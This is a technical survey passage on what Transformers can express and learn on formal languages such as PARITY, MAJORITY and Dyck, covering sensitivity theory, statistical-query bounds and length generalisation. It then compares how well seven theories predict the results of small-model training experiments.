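Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, separated the two cases by averaging over inputs and keeping track of layer normalisation. If the entries of a vector are almost equal, this step greatly magnifies the differences between them. The "blowup" of a network on a string is, roughly, the largest magnification in each layer, multiplied over all layers. Hahn and Rofin proved that

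C · (average of blowup²) ≥ S(n) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where S(n) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads and C depends on the size of the weights and embeddings. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For MAJORITY, it falls from 0.37 to 0.26. A Transformer for PARITY therefore needs more extreme rescaling, or larger weights, as strings get longer.

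In practice, layer normalisation adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the magnification. Hahn and Rofin showed that a network with L layers then has a sensitivity of at most about C · log n / ε^(L/2) on nearly all strings. So if ε and the sizes of the weights and embeddings stay fixed, no such network recognises PARITY at every length. Chiang and Cholak's construction needs ε = 0. But with two layers, C = 1 and the common setting ε = 0.00001, PARITY's sensitivity would not exceed this limit until strings reached about 1.4 million bits.

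### Why sensitive functions have sharp minima

A network that relies on extreme rescaling is fragile. Suppose a vector's entries have a spread of 0.001, and a later step needs that difference magnified a thousandfold. If a small change to the weights raises the spread to 0.02, the magnification drops to 50 and the network loses most of its sensitivity.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness. They shift all the weights except the position embeddings by a random vector of length ρ and take the average squared change in the output, where the answers are −1 and +1. If the vectors inside the network have more than 12 times as many entries as the network has layers, the sharpness on long strings is at least

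S(n)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width),

even as ρ shrinks towards zero. For PARITY, S(n)/n is 1. A change of that size is what we would see if the shifted network output 0, halfway between yes and no, on every string. For MAJORITY, S(n)/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not predict a sharp minimum.

The shifted network fails on PARITY beyond some length, however small the shift. A network trained to weights that are only close to a correct solution therefore cannot generalise to all lengths. Hahn and Rofin also conclude that highly sensitive Transformers occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights, which fits an earlier finding that randomly initialised Transformers have low sensitivity.

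The theory also explains why chain of thought helps with PARITY. Circuit classes cannot explain this because PARITY is already in TC0. When a model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends on only two tokens, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is.

Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on PARITY, MAJORITY, the first bit and the mean, at lengths from 4 to 30. For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length, while for the other three it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss on PARITY suddenly fell. With chain of thought, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits.

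In another test, they trained networks on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by random functions. When the networks labelled the remaining strings, the resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New networks trained on these smoother functions also had flatter minima than networks trained on the originals. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found low sensitivity went with flatter minima and better robustness for functions with more than two possible outputs.

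The theorem describes the region around a solution but does not prove that gradient descent fails to reach it. In 39 runs at length 25, training did reach a sharp minimum for PARITY. The sharpness measurements also exclude runs that failed to converge, so they cannot show how sharpness relates to failure. The theorem covers only encoders with a single output, and it does not give the length at which learning becomes difficult. I think it is the best available explanation of why Transformers learn MAJORITY more easily than PARITY, but it needs the further assumption that training tends to settle in flat regions.

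### Parity over a hidden subset of bits

An older hardness result concerns a different parity problem. The learner sees random strings of n bits, each labelled with the parity of the same k bits, and must work out which bits those are. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible subsets.

Fifteen labels carry enough information to tell 19,600 subsets apart. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and an algorithm can solve the system quickly. But a learner that judges its guesses by their accuracy can't detect partial progress. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess with two of the three bits right is no more accurate than random guessing.

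In the statistical-query model, a learner can ask only for averages over the data, such as how often the label agrees with some function, and each average comes with a small error τ. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* states the basic theorem that if a class contains d nearly uncorrelated functions, then either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least ½ · d^(1/3). For parities of k hidden bits out of n, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a sharper bound, on the order of nᵏ queries when τ is constant. A gradient computed on a large batch is also an average over the data with a small error, so the bound applies to gradient descent on any architecture.

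The language PARITY involves all n bits, so there is only one candidate. A statistical-query learner can output it without asking anything, as Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, point out. The two theories therefore make different predictions, shown here for strings of 50 bits:

| Task | Average sensitivity | Candidate functions | Obstacle predicted by |
|---|---|---|---|
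| PARITY | 50 | 1 | Sensitivity |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 3 | 19,600 | Statistical queries |
| Parity of 25 hidden bits | 25 | About 126 trillion | Both |
| MAJORITY | 5.6 | 1 | Neither |

Abbe and colleagues also showed, for two-layer feedforward networks rather than Transformers, that how hard a single known function is to learn can depend on the starting weights. If every first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, gradient descent learns PARITY perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in n. If the weights are initially drawn from a normal distribution, noisy gradient descent with one standard loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

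Training succeeds because the output layer only has to decode a count. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, a neuron with weights of +1 and −1 computes n minus twice the number of places where the string and the weights differ. Whether the number of differences is even or odd determines the string's parity, apart from a sign that is fixed for each neuron. With normally distributed weights, the sum no longer gives this count.

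Transformers can learn parities of a few hidden bits. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, trained them on parities of three hidden bits among 10, 15 or 20. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Barak and colleagues found the same pattern in several architectures, with up to four hidden bits among 30, and the number of steps grew roughly as the statistical-query bound predicts. In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, so the networks were not searching at random. For feedforward networks, Barak and colleagues proved that the average gradient already differs slightly between hidden and irrelevant bits, and that gradient descent gradually amplifies this difference, although the loss does not reflect it until late in training.

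### How many examples are enough

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on new data. Edelman and colleagues bounded it for Transformers with a covering number, which counts the functions in a class, treating those with nearly identical outputs on the sample as one. Learning a class with fewer distinct functions takes fewer examples, because fewer wrong functions can fit the data by chance.

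For Transformers with bounded weights, the logarithm of this count grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is because softmax weights add up to 1, so if every score changes by at most a small amount, the head's output changes by a proportionally small amount, however many positions there are. But the bound can be exponential in the number of layers, and trainable position embeddings can make it grow in proportion to the input length.

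Edelman and colleagues then asked which functions small weights can express. One head can pick out s relevant positions among T, and a feedforward step can store the answer for each of the 2ˢ combinations of their values. Such sparse functions should therefore need little data even when inputs are long. In an experiment, a Transformer had to find three hidden bits among 400 and compute their AND. There are about 10.6 million possible triples and each label carries at most one bit of information, so any learner needs at least 24 examples. In the training runs they show, the Transformer overfitted with 100 examples and found the right rule with 200.

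This theory assumes that the learner has found weights that fit, so it does not bound the time needed to find them. It gives similar sample bounds for the parity of three hidden bits and for their AND, but gradient descent takes far more steps to learn the parity. The theory also doesn't prove that PARITY is hard to learn, because an upper bound on the data needed for some functions implies nothing about other functions.

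Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, turned C-RASP constructions into sample bounds. Their learner, called guess and check, draws all the weights at random from a finite set of Q values and starts again until a network classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a random network computes the target function with probability p. The learner then reaches an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

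(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

Each example eliminates some of the wrong networks. After enough examples, wrong networks that fit them all by chance are much rarer than correct ones, so the first network to pass the check is probably a good one.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues bound p by placing the small network compiled from a C-RASP program inside a wide one. Some of the wide network's weights must equal those of the small network, and others must be zero so that the rest of the network cannot affect this computation. If this fixes M weights, p is at least 1/Q^M. Because the remaining weights can take any value, M grows only in proportion to the width d, while the total number of weights grows like d².

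The paper's example is DYCK-1, with a program of seven operations and nine variables. For a network with seven layers and a width of 1,000, the formula fixes at least 647,000 of roughly 42 million weights. With 16-bit weights and an error of 1%, the bound comes to about 720 million examples, compared with some 47 billion if we count every weight. Both numbers are still enormous for a task that a five-line program can solve. The learner is also purely theoretical, because with p at its lower bound, the number of guesses it would need has over three million digits. The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantee covers only new strings from the same distribution as the training data, not longer ones.

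### Length generalisation with an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a guarantee about generalizing to strings longer than those used in training. Among all decoders with a context of n symbols that give the right output on every string of up to n/2 symbols, their learner picks one that is almost as simple as possible. Simplicity is measured by adding up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions that is based on position alone. Width is not counted. Position embeddings must also work the same way wherever the input begins within the context.

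The theorem covers functions that one fixed algorithm computes at every length. The algorithm may use position only to let a head look a fixed distance back or to tell where a symbol falls in a repeating cycle, such as odd and even positions. For these functions, the chosen networks are correct on all strings of up to n symbols once n is large enough. The simplicity measure leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include a failure for each, only correct algorithms remain.

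Every C-RASP program meets the condition, even with these two uses of position added, so the guarantee covers MAJORITY and DYCK-1. PARITY, copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers do not meet the condition. Copying fails for much the same reason that C-RASP cannot express DYCK-2, which is that counts can carry only about log n bits of information from the first half of the input to the second. Copying strings without repeated symbols does meet the condition, because a head can find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and copy the symbol that came after it.

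Another excluded language consists of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is a b, such as "aabee". This language is star-free, so Transformers with unique hard attention can recognise it, and it lies inside AC0. MAJORITY lies outside AC0 but inside C-RASP, so AC0 and C-RASP give opposite predictions for both languages. To test which predicts better, Huang and colleagues trained decoders on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. The networks generalised on the 13 regular languages that had a C-RASP program with the two uses of position, and failed on the others, including the one with the trailing e's. C-RASP predicted the results much better than circuit classes did. The comparison was not entirely blind, because Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked on lengths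 up to 100.

This learner sees all short strings, which for bit strings of up to 50 symbols means more than two quadrillion, and it always finds a solution close to the simplest. In real training, gradient descent sees only a sample and may stop at a solution that is far from the simplest. The guarantee also doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. Failing the condition doesn't prove that a network cannot generalise from length n/2 to n, because Huang and colleagues could only rule out generalisation when test strings may be longer than training strings by an arbitrary factor.

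*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute, for C-RASP programs in general, a training length sufficient to guarantee generalization to longer strings. Such an algorithm would let us decide whether two programs accept the same strings by comparing them on every string up to that length, and this problem is undecidable. The limit applies to every learner, since two programs that agree on all the training strings produce identical data. The paper does give a computable, exponential bound for a fragment of C-RASP that matches one version of fixed-precision Transformers.

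### Chain of thought that generalises

With enough steps of chain of thought, Transformers can express any computation. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked how much of this power remains if the model must generalise to chains longer than those in training. They applied the learner of Huang and colleagues to the prediction of each next token. They proved that if a C-RASP program with the two uses of position can produce the chain of thought for a language, that language is in TC0. For a language outside TC0, the learner therefore fails at infinitely many training lengths, provided the test strings are sufficiently longer than the training strings.

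Two steps in the usual simulation of a Turing machine are difficult. The model has to refer to arbitrary squares of the tape, but a fixed vocabulary cannot contain a separate name for every square. It also has to find when the machine last wrote on a square, which is the same kind of problem as finding the last symbol other than e.

Kraus and colleagues solve both problems by changing what the model writes. Each square gets a unique "signpost" token, so the vocabulary grows with the input. The model then records changes instead of values. Suppose the log for one square contains

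0→1, 1→0, 0→1.

There are two changes to 1 and one change from 1, so the square now holds a 1. The model only needs to count the entries, regardless of their order. With this format, the idealised learner can generalise on any computation a Turing machine can carry out, and the chain's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

The format of the intermediate steps matters even for PARITY, which is in TC0. If the model writes the running answer after each bit, it must find the next input bit at every step, and this kind of lookup does not generalise well. Kraus and colleagues instead have the model alternate between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are 1s in the input, so it only has to compare two counts. For 1101, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last token is the answer.

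Kraus and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 25 million parameters on chains for inputs of up to 30 or 50 symbols. On PARITY, the counting format worked at twice the training length, while the usual format failed. On the shuffling problem, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results. These networks learned by ordinary gradient descent, but the paper reports only the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer inputs.

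The TC0 ceiling depends on the fixed vocabulary, the position encodings and the idealised learner. According to Kraus and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues had already avoided it with custom position encodings that no one has yet used to train language models. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) concludes from the ceiling that, if TC0 differs from NC1, Transformers cannot learn to interpret sentences with arbitrarily deep nesting, because that task includes evaluating Boolean formulas. This conclusion follows for the idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary, but not for gradient descent. It also does not explain scores on the benchmarks that Wei discusses, which test nesting only up to depth 12.

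### Proofs that follow gradient descent

A few theorems describe gradient descent step by step, but only for very small networks. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a Transformer with one layer and one head that has to learn whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. The alphabet has d symbols, and the network must also learn which one matters.

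The network has an attention score and an output weight for each symbol. Its output is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. A perfect network gives the target symbol a high attention score and an output weight of 2, and gives every other symbol an output weight of 0. Its output is close to 2 − 1 = 1 if the target is present, because almost all attention goes to it, and 0 − 1 = −1 if not.

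Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that the order of training matters. Training only the attention scores or only the output weights fails for some target symbols, however long it continues. Taking one step on the attention scores, starting from equal scores, and then fully training the output weights also fails for some target symbols. Training succeeds when it takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention scores, and then trains the output weights further. The gradient for a symbol's attention score depends on how far its output weight is from the average, so the gradients for all attention scores are zero when the output weights are equal.

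This schedule is a simplification, since developers train all layers together. But when Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both parts together, the output weights still separated first, then the attention scores. Their main theorem assumes unlimited data, but they extended it to a finite sample on the order of d log d strings.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, train both parts at once, but their attention scores depend only on positions, not on the symbols there. The network must learn which fixed positions to average and what to do with the result. With unlimited random data, gradient descent recovers the correct weights, and after T steps the remaining error is proportional to 1/T. Theorems of this kind cover tasks such as averaging neighbouring patches of an image, but not tasks where attention must look things up by content.

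According to Kraus and colleagues, Yu Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that a Transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to track a sequence of rearrangements using chain of thought, and generalise to longer sequences. The proof needs a vocabulary that grows with the input, with a separate identifier for each step. A quite different kind of analysis of the shuffling problem also relies on such a vocabulary.

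*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies networks that look for a path between two points in a directed graph by depth-first search. The network follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks and tries another, writing each point it visits as a token. Ma and Sojoudi proved that for dense graphs with N points, a one-layer network needs a size (heads × width × bits of precision) on the order of N², while a two-layer network needs only about N log N. For 1,000 points, this is a million against about ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. With L ≥ 3 layers, the network can check for the goal 2^(L−3) + 1 steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten.

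Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the two-layer solution. They used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and tracked the attention parameters that matter for the task. The training data were search traces chosen so that no point in the graph had a special role, which keeps the equations simple enough to solve. The trained network can search graphs it has not seen, but not larger ones, because its vectors reserve entries for each of the N points. All the proofs have been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. They do not show whether a network would learn the same algorithm from less carefully chosen data.

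## Controlled experiments: small Transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can test the circuit bounds and the theorems about learning by training small Transformers from scratch on formal languages. They generate the data themselves, so they know the right answer for every string and can test the networks on lengths that never occurred in training.

### Early experiments on counting and regular languages

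Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained Transformers with at most four layers on 27 languages. For most languages, they trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested on two sets of longer strings, one with 51 to 100 symbols and the other with 101 to 150. After each symbol, the network had to predict which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

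The networks did well on several languages that need only counting. One of these has two kinds of bracket and requires each kind to balance on its own, so it allows ([)]. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, a network with masking but no position encoding got 93% right. Accuracy was 63.3% with absolute position encodings and 3.8% with relative ones, which depend on the distance between two positions. In the successful networks, the heads spread their attention evenly, and their outputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of unclosed brackets divided by the length so far. The networks had learned the counting method that C-RASP later turned into a programming language.

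Some languages that circuit complexity ranks as simpler were harder for Transformers to learn. DYCK-1 lies outside AC0, but its restriction to brackets nested at most two deep is star-free and therefore inside AC0. Without position encodings, Transformers learned DYCK-1 but could not recognise the restricted language. An evenly averaging head returns the same value after (( as after (((, so the network cannot determine whether another opening bracket is legal. With position encodings, Transformers got 74.6% of the strings right at the training lengths and 3.1% at longer ones. LSTMs scored 100% at both sets of lengths.

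The choice of position encoding could also determine whether a network learned a language. With an encoding that alternates between +1 and −1, a Transformer perfectly recognised strings of a's of even length, including strings longer than those in training. With the same encoding, it failed completely when the length had to be a multiple of four, which requires a pattern that repeats every four positions.

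Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy, an older classification of languages by grammar, predicts which networks generalise to longer inputs. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols, and reported the best run for each architecture. The hierarchy described recurrent networks fairly well. A plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks, and adding a stack or a tape let it solve most of the tasks at higher levels of the hierarchy.

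The Chomsky hierarchy matched the results poorly. Transformers scored above 90% on only two tasks, at opposite ends of the hierarchy: checking whether a string's first and last symbols match, and sorting symbols from a small alphabet. On PARITY, which is regular, they scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Circuit classes explain some of this pattern, since sorting a small alphabet needs only counts, which attention heads can compute by averaging. But these classes don't explain why Transformers scored 54.3%, close to guessing, on binary addition, which is in AC0.

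Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding position and suspected that all of them fail on longer strings because those strings produce values that did not occur in training. In the string-reversal task, first-layer activations looked similar for lengths 40 and 50 but completely different for length 150.

A Transformer that fails on longer strings may still succeed at the training lengths. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that output a finite automaton's state after every symbol of an input of length T. A shortcut is a solution that needs far fewer than T layers. For PARITY, one layer is enough if its feedforward step can grow with T. Liu and colleagues proved that constant-depth shortcuts exist for every automaton that does not contain a problem like tracking the order of five objects as they are shuffled. For the other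 automata, such shortcuts exist only if TC0 equals NC1.

With ordinary training, shallow Transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, but these generalised poorly to unseen lengths. When Liu and colleagues instead trained Transformers to write out the states one by one and biased their attention towards recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step method. An experiment at a fixed length therefore gives little evidence of whether a network has learned a rule that works at every length, which is what the circuit bounds concern.

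### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on the same tasks, testing separately for success at the training length and on longer inputs. Five of the theories are star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and average sensitivity. The other two treat attention as communication:

- **MPC (massively parallel computation).** Many machines each hold a small share of the input. In each round, every machine computes anything it likes from its share and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others. A task is easy if a constant number of rounds is enough.
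- **BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles).** Someone cuts the input in two at an arbitrary point. A task is easy if one can always compute the answer from the second part, a summary of the first part with a fixed number of bits, and a fixed number of symbols picked from the first part. PARITY is easy, because one bit summarises the first part. MAJORITY is hard, because a count takes about log n bits.

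Altabaa and colleagues turned each theory into a rule that labels tasks easy or hard. Under AC0 or TC0, a task is easy if it belongs to that class. Under C-RASP, it is easy if a program of fixed size solves it. Under average sensitivity, it is hard if the sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. Where the literature did not settle a task's label, they proved it or relied on a standard conjecture.

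The theorems do not fully support these rules. TC0 is an upper bound, so calling a task "easy" because it is in TC0 means only that the bound does not rule it out.

The tasks fall into seven groups:

- **Whole-string questions:** whether all bits are 1 or any bit is 1, MAJORITY, and PARITY.
- **Lookup by position:** the input is a list followed by a position, and the network returns the symbol there. In harder versions it retrieves two or three bits and combines them with AND, OR or parity.
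- **Hidden positions:** the network computes AND, OR or parity of a few fixed bits, but has to discover from examples which bits matter.
- **Binary addition.**
- **Brackets:** DYCK-1 and DYCK-2, each with and without a limit on nesting depth.
- **Induction:** one hop goes back to the previous occurrence of the current symbol and then moves to the symbol after it. In "c d a c b a", one hop from the final a leads to c, and a second hop leads to d.
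- **Graphs:** given a list of edges, the network decides whether a particular edge is on the list, or whether a path connects two points.

For the in-distribution test, they used a decoder with four layers, four heads, vectors of 256 entries and rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. They trained separate networks for each input size n from 8 to 256, with 256 to 65,536 training examples and five random seeds. Every run took 2,048 steps, so networks repeated smaller training sets more often. They rescaled accuracy so that always giving the most common answer scored 0% and perfect answers scored 100%. For addition and brackets, they instead reported how often the entire output was correct. They counted a task as easy if any of the 25 runs at n = 256 reached 90%.

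For the length test, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They used 27 configurations (three model sizes with nine position encodings), again with five seeds each. A task counted as easy if any trained network scored at least 90% at every size. Both this criterion and the earlier one are generous, since they require only one successful run, out of 135 here and 25 in the earlier test.

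The table gives every prediction and outcome, with E for easy and H for hard. TC0 and MPC share a column because their predictions are identical. Average sensitivity applies to only nine of the tasks. The length test used a different version of the lookup tasks, so those rows have no outcome for longer inputs.

| Task | Star-free | AC0 | TC0, MPC | C-RASP | BAPO | Sensitivity | Learned at n = 256 | Longer inputs |
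|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or any bits 1 | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| MAJORITY | H | H | E | E | H | E | E | E |
| PARITY | H | H | E | H | E | H | H | H |
| Lookup by position | H | E | E | H | E | E | E | – |
| Lookup, then AND/OR | H | E | E | H | E | E | H | – |
| Lookup, then parity | H | E | E | H | E | E | H | – |
| Hidden bits, AND/OR | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
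| Hidden bits, parity | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Binary addition | H | E | E | H | H | E | H | H |
| DYCK-1, limited depth | E | E | E | E | E | – | E | H |
| DYCK-1 | H | H | E | E | H | – | H | E |
| DYCK-2, limited depth | E | E | E | E | E | – | E | H |
| DYCK-2 | H | H | E | H | H | – | H | H |
| Induction, 1 hop | E | E | E | H | E | – | E | E |
| Induction, 2 hops | E | E | E | H | E | – | H | H |
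| Induction, 3 hops | E | E | E | H | E | – | H | H |
| Edge on the list | H | E | E | H | E | – | H | H |
| Path, directed | H | H | H | H | H | – | H | H |
| Path, undirected | H | H | H | H | H | – | H | H |

### MAJORITY and PARITY

The networks learned MAJORITY at every size, and some that trained on inputs of at most 32 bits still passed on 256-bit inputs. Transformers with unique hard attention can recognize only languages in AC0, and MAJORITY is not in AC0, so unique hard attention is the wrong model for this task. Merrill and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022 from their own training runs.

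The 90% mark is demanding here, though it does not require a perfect network. About 5% of random 256-bit strings have exactly as many 1s as 0s, and the task counts these ties as 1. A network that got every tie wrong and everything else right would score 89.5% and fail. To reach 90%, a network must therefore place its cut-off within about one bit of the right value.

The five networks failed to learn PARITY even at n = 8. With 65,536 training examples, they correctly classified only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so each one came up about 2,000 times during training. Each network had roughly three million weights, far more than it needed to store 256 answers.

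Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation but do not explain why the networks failed to memorise so few strings. A likely reason is that in PARITY, as in the parity of hidden bits, a rule that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance, so the loss barely improves until the output depends on all eight bits together. A small training set has chance patterns that a network can start to fit, but a set of 65,536 examples has almost none, because each of the 256 strings appears about equally often.

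The training recipe probably matters too. The runs were short and used a constant learning rate. Other researchers have trained Transformers to fit PARITY on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin did so at length 25. Bhattamishra and colleagues got 68.7% of strings completely right at their training lengths of up to 50, though their network had a target after every symbol instead of one answer at the end. The failure at n = 8 therefore doesn't show that Transformers in general cannot fit eight-bit PARITY, only that this recipe does not find a solution.

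It also shows that star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predict that PARITY is hard but don't explain why these networks failed, since none of them rules out a network that handles eight bits. Average sensitivity comes closer to explaining the failure, because it concerns how hard a solution is to reach and keep. But Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the neighbourhood of a solution, and these networks never got near one.

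### Looking things up and following links

Lookup by position was learnable at every size, although it counts as hard under C-RASP. This agrees with the exponential separation that Altabaa and colleagues proved between C-RASP and softmax heads on a similar task.

Adding a small computation after the lookup made the task much harder to learn. Networks that had to combine the retrieved bits with AND or OR succeeded only up to sizes between 16 and 64, although more training data seemed to help. Networks did not learn to compute the parity of the retrieved bits. All these tasks are in both TC0 and AC0, so membership in either class does not distinguish them.

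The parity of two hidden bits barely counted as easy, since at most one of the 25 runs succeeded at each size from n = 64 upwards. Statistical-query theory predicts a trend of this kind because the number of possible pairs grows from 28 at n = 8 to 32,640 at n = 256. If the criterion had required most runs to succeed, the task would have counted as hard, and every theory's prediction would have been wrong.

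Induction gives the clearest disagreement between C-RASP and the circuit classes. All the other theories that apply label it easy for any fixed number of hops, while C-RASP labels even one hop hard. The proof uses a result of Huang and colleagues that C-RASP cannot tell whether a string over a, b and e contains two b's with nothing but e's between them. To turn this question into induction, write "qa" for each a, "qb" for each b and "ee" for each e. The string "beb" then becomes

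q b e e q b.

At the second q, one hop goes back to the first q and returns the symbol after it, b. A program for one-hop induction would therefore give the last non-e letter before each q. One more count could then check whether a b ever follows another b in this sense, which would contradict the result of Huang and colleagues.

Trained networks nevertheless learned one hop, and 5 of the 27 configurations also succeeded on longer inputs. This is weaker evidence against C-RASP than it seems, because the test strings allowed a shortcut. They used four symbols, and each symbol was chosen at random from the three that differed from the one before it. As a result, the previous occurrence of the last symbol lay within seven positions in 91% of long strings, whatever their exact length. A network whose heads looked back only seven positions would pass the 90% mark, and the version of C-RASP that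 allows heads to look back a fixed distance can express this shortcut. Testing whether networks learned the general method or the shortcut would require strings in which the matching symbol is often far away.

Training succeeded on two hops only at n = 8 and never on three hops. Both results count as correct predictions of C-RASP, but the proof for k hops needs an alphabet of k + 3 symbols. The experiment used four symbols, so the proof covers only one hop, where the prediction failed. A rule that uses a somewhat longer window would also solve most test strings with two or three hops, so the models probably failed because training did not find such a rule, not because none exists.

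### Edges, paths and addition

A network can decide whether an edge is on a list just by comparing the query with each entry. The task is in AC0, but the networks failed to learn it when they had to give one answer at the end.

Altabaa and colleagues then put the query before the list, so that the network could compare it with each edge as it read the list, and gave a label for every edge as well as for the final answer. The same architecture now succeeded at every size except n = 128, where the best run scored 87%. One configuration trained on up to 32 edges also worked on 256. This rules out a lack of expressive power as the cause of the original failure. Because the input order and the labels changed together, the experiment does not show which change made the difference.

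Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is the only kind of task classified as hard under every applicable theory. For TC0, MPC and C-RASP, this classification depends on unproven conjectures. The networks failed at the task, but they failed even on graphs with eight points and eight edges. A limit that applies only as inputs grow cannot explain failure on graphs that small.

The networks learned to add binary numbers only when the numbers were short. Accuracy at larger sizes rose with more data and varied widely between seeds, which again suggests trouble with learning. The theoretical predictions are also about checking whether a proposed sum is right, while the trained networks had to write out the sum bit by bit. The bracket tasks have a similar mismatch, since the theories treat them as yes/no questions while the networks predicted which symbols could come next. This matters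 less, because a network that predicts every set of legal symbols correctly can also decide whether the string is well nested.

### Brackets and position encodings

Networks learned DYCK-1 and DYCK-2 at every size when brackets were nested at most four deep, but did not generalise to much longer strings. Without a depth limit, they succeeded only up to 64 pairs of brackets.

DYCK-1 without a limit had the opposite pattern on the length test. Only one of 135 networks succeeded, working on up to 256 pairs after training on up to 32. Its only position encoding was a marker at the start of the string. C-RASP's counting program for DYCK-1 compiles into almost exactly this setting. The marker also removes the ambiguity that Bhattamishra's networks faced. If it counts as 0 and an opening bracket as 1, an averaging head returns 2/3 after (( and 3/4 after (((.

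The in-distribution test used only rotary encoding, which probably explains the "hard" outcome for DYCK-1. That outcome counts against both C-RASP and TC0 in the scores, although a small Transformer without rotary encoding learned the task from shorter strings.

No positional encoding was best on every task. Sine-and-cosine encodings generalised on a version of lookup by position in which queries were limited to the first 20 positions, while relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. Networks whose heads all averaged evenly did much worse on many tasks. Allowing heads to attend to later positions made little difference to most results.

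These findings fit the earlier experiments, including the ranking of encodings that Merrill and colleagues observed on MAJORITY. But omitting position encodings does not always help Transformers generalise to longer inputs, because some tasks need the position information. The theory of Huang and colleagues partly explains this, since it gives different versions of C-RASP for different kinds of position information, but it covers only their idealised learner.

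### How well the theories score

C-RASP gave the most correct predictions on both tests. The following table splits the in-distribution score by type of prediction and adds a baseline that always predicts "hard".

| Theory | "Easy" and correct | "Hard" and correct | Total in distribution | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
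| AC0 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Always "hard" | – | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 |

The always-hard rule predicts more tasks correctly than TC0 and MPC, both in distribution and on longer inputs. Compared with AC0 and BAPO, it predicts one fewer task correctly in distribution and two more on longer inputs. Star-free languages predict four more tasks correctly than the rule in distribution but only equal it on longer inputs. C-RASP is the only one of these theories to do better than the rule on both tests.

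Average sensitivity correctly predicted the results on 6 of 9 tasks in distribution and 5 of 6 on longer inputs, while the always-hard rule would have been right on 4 and 2. Sensitivity labels every task easy except PARITY, so in each setting it gets only one more task right than a rule that always answers "easy".

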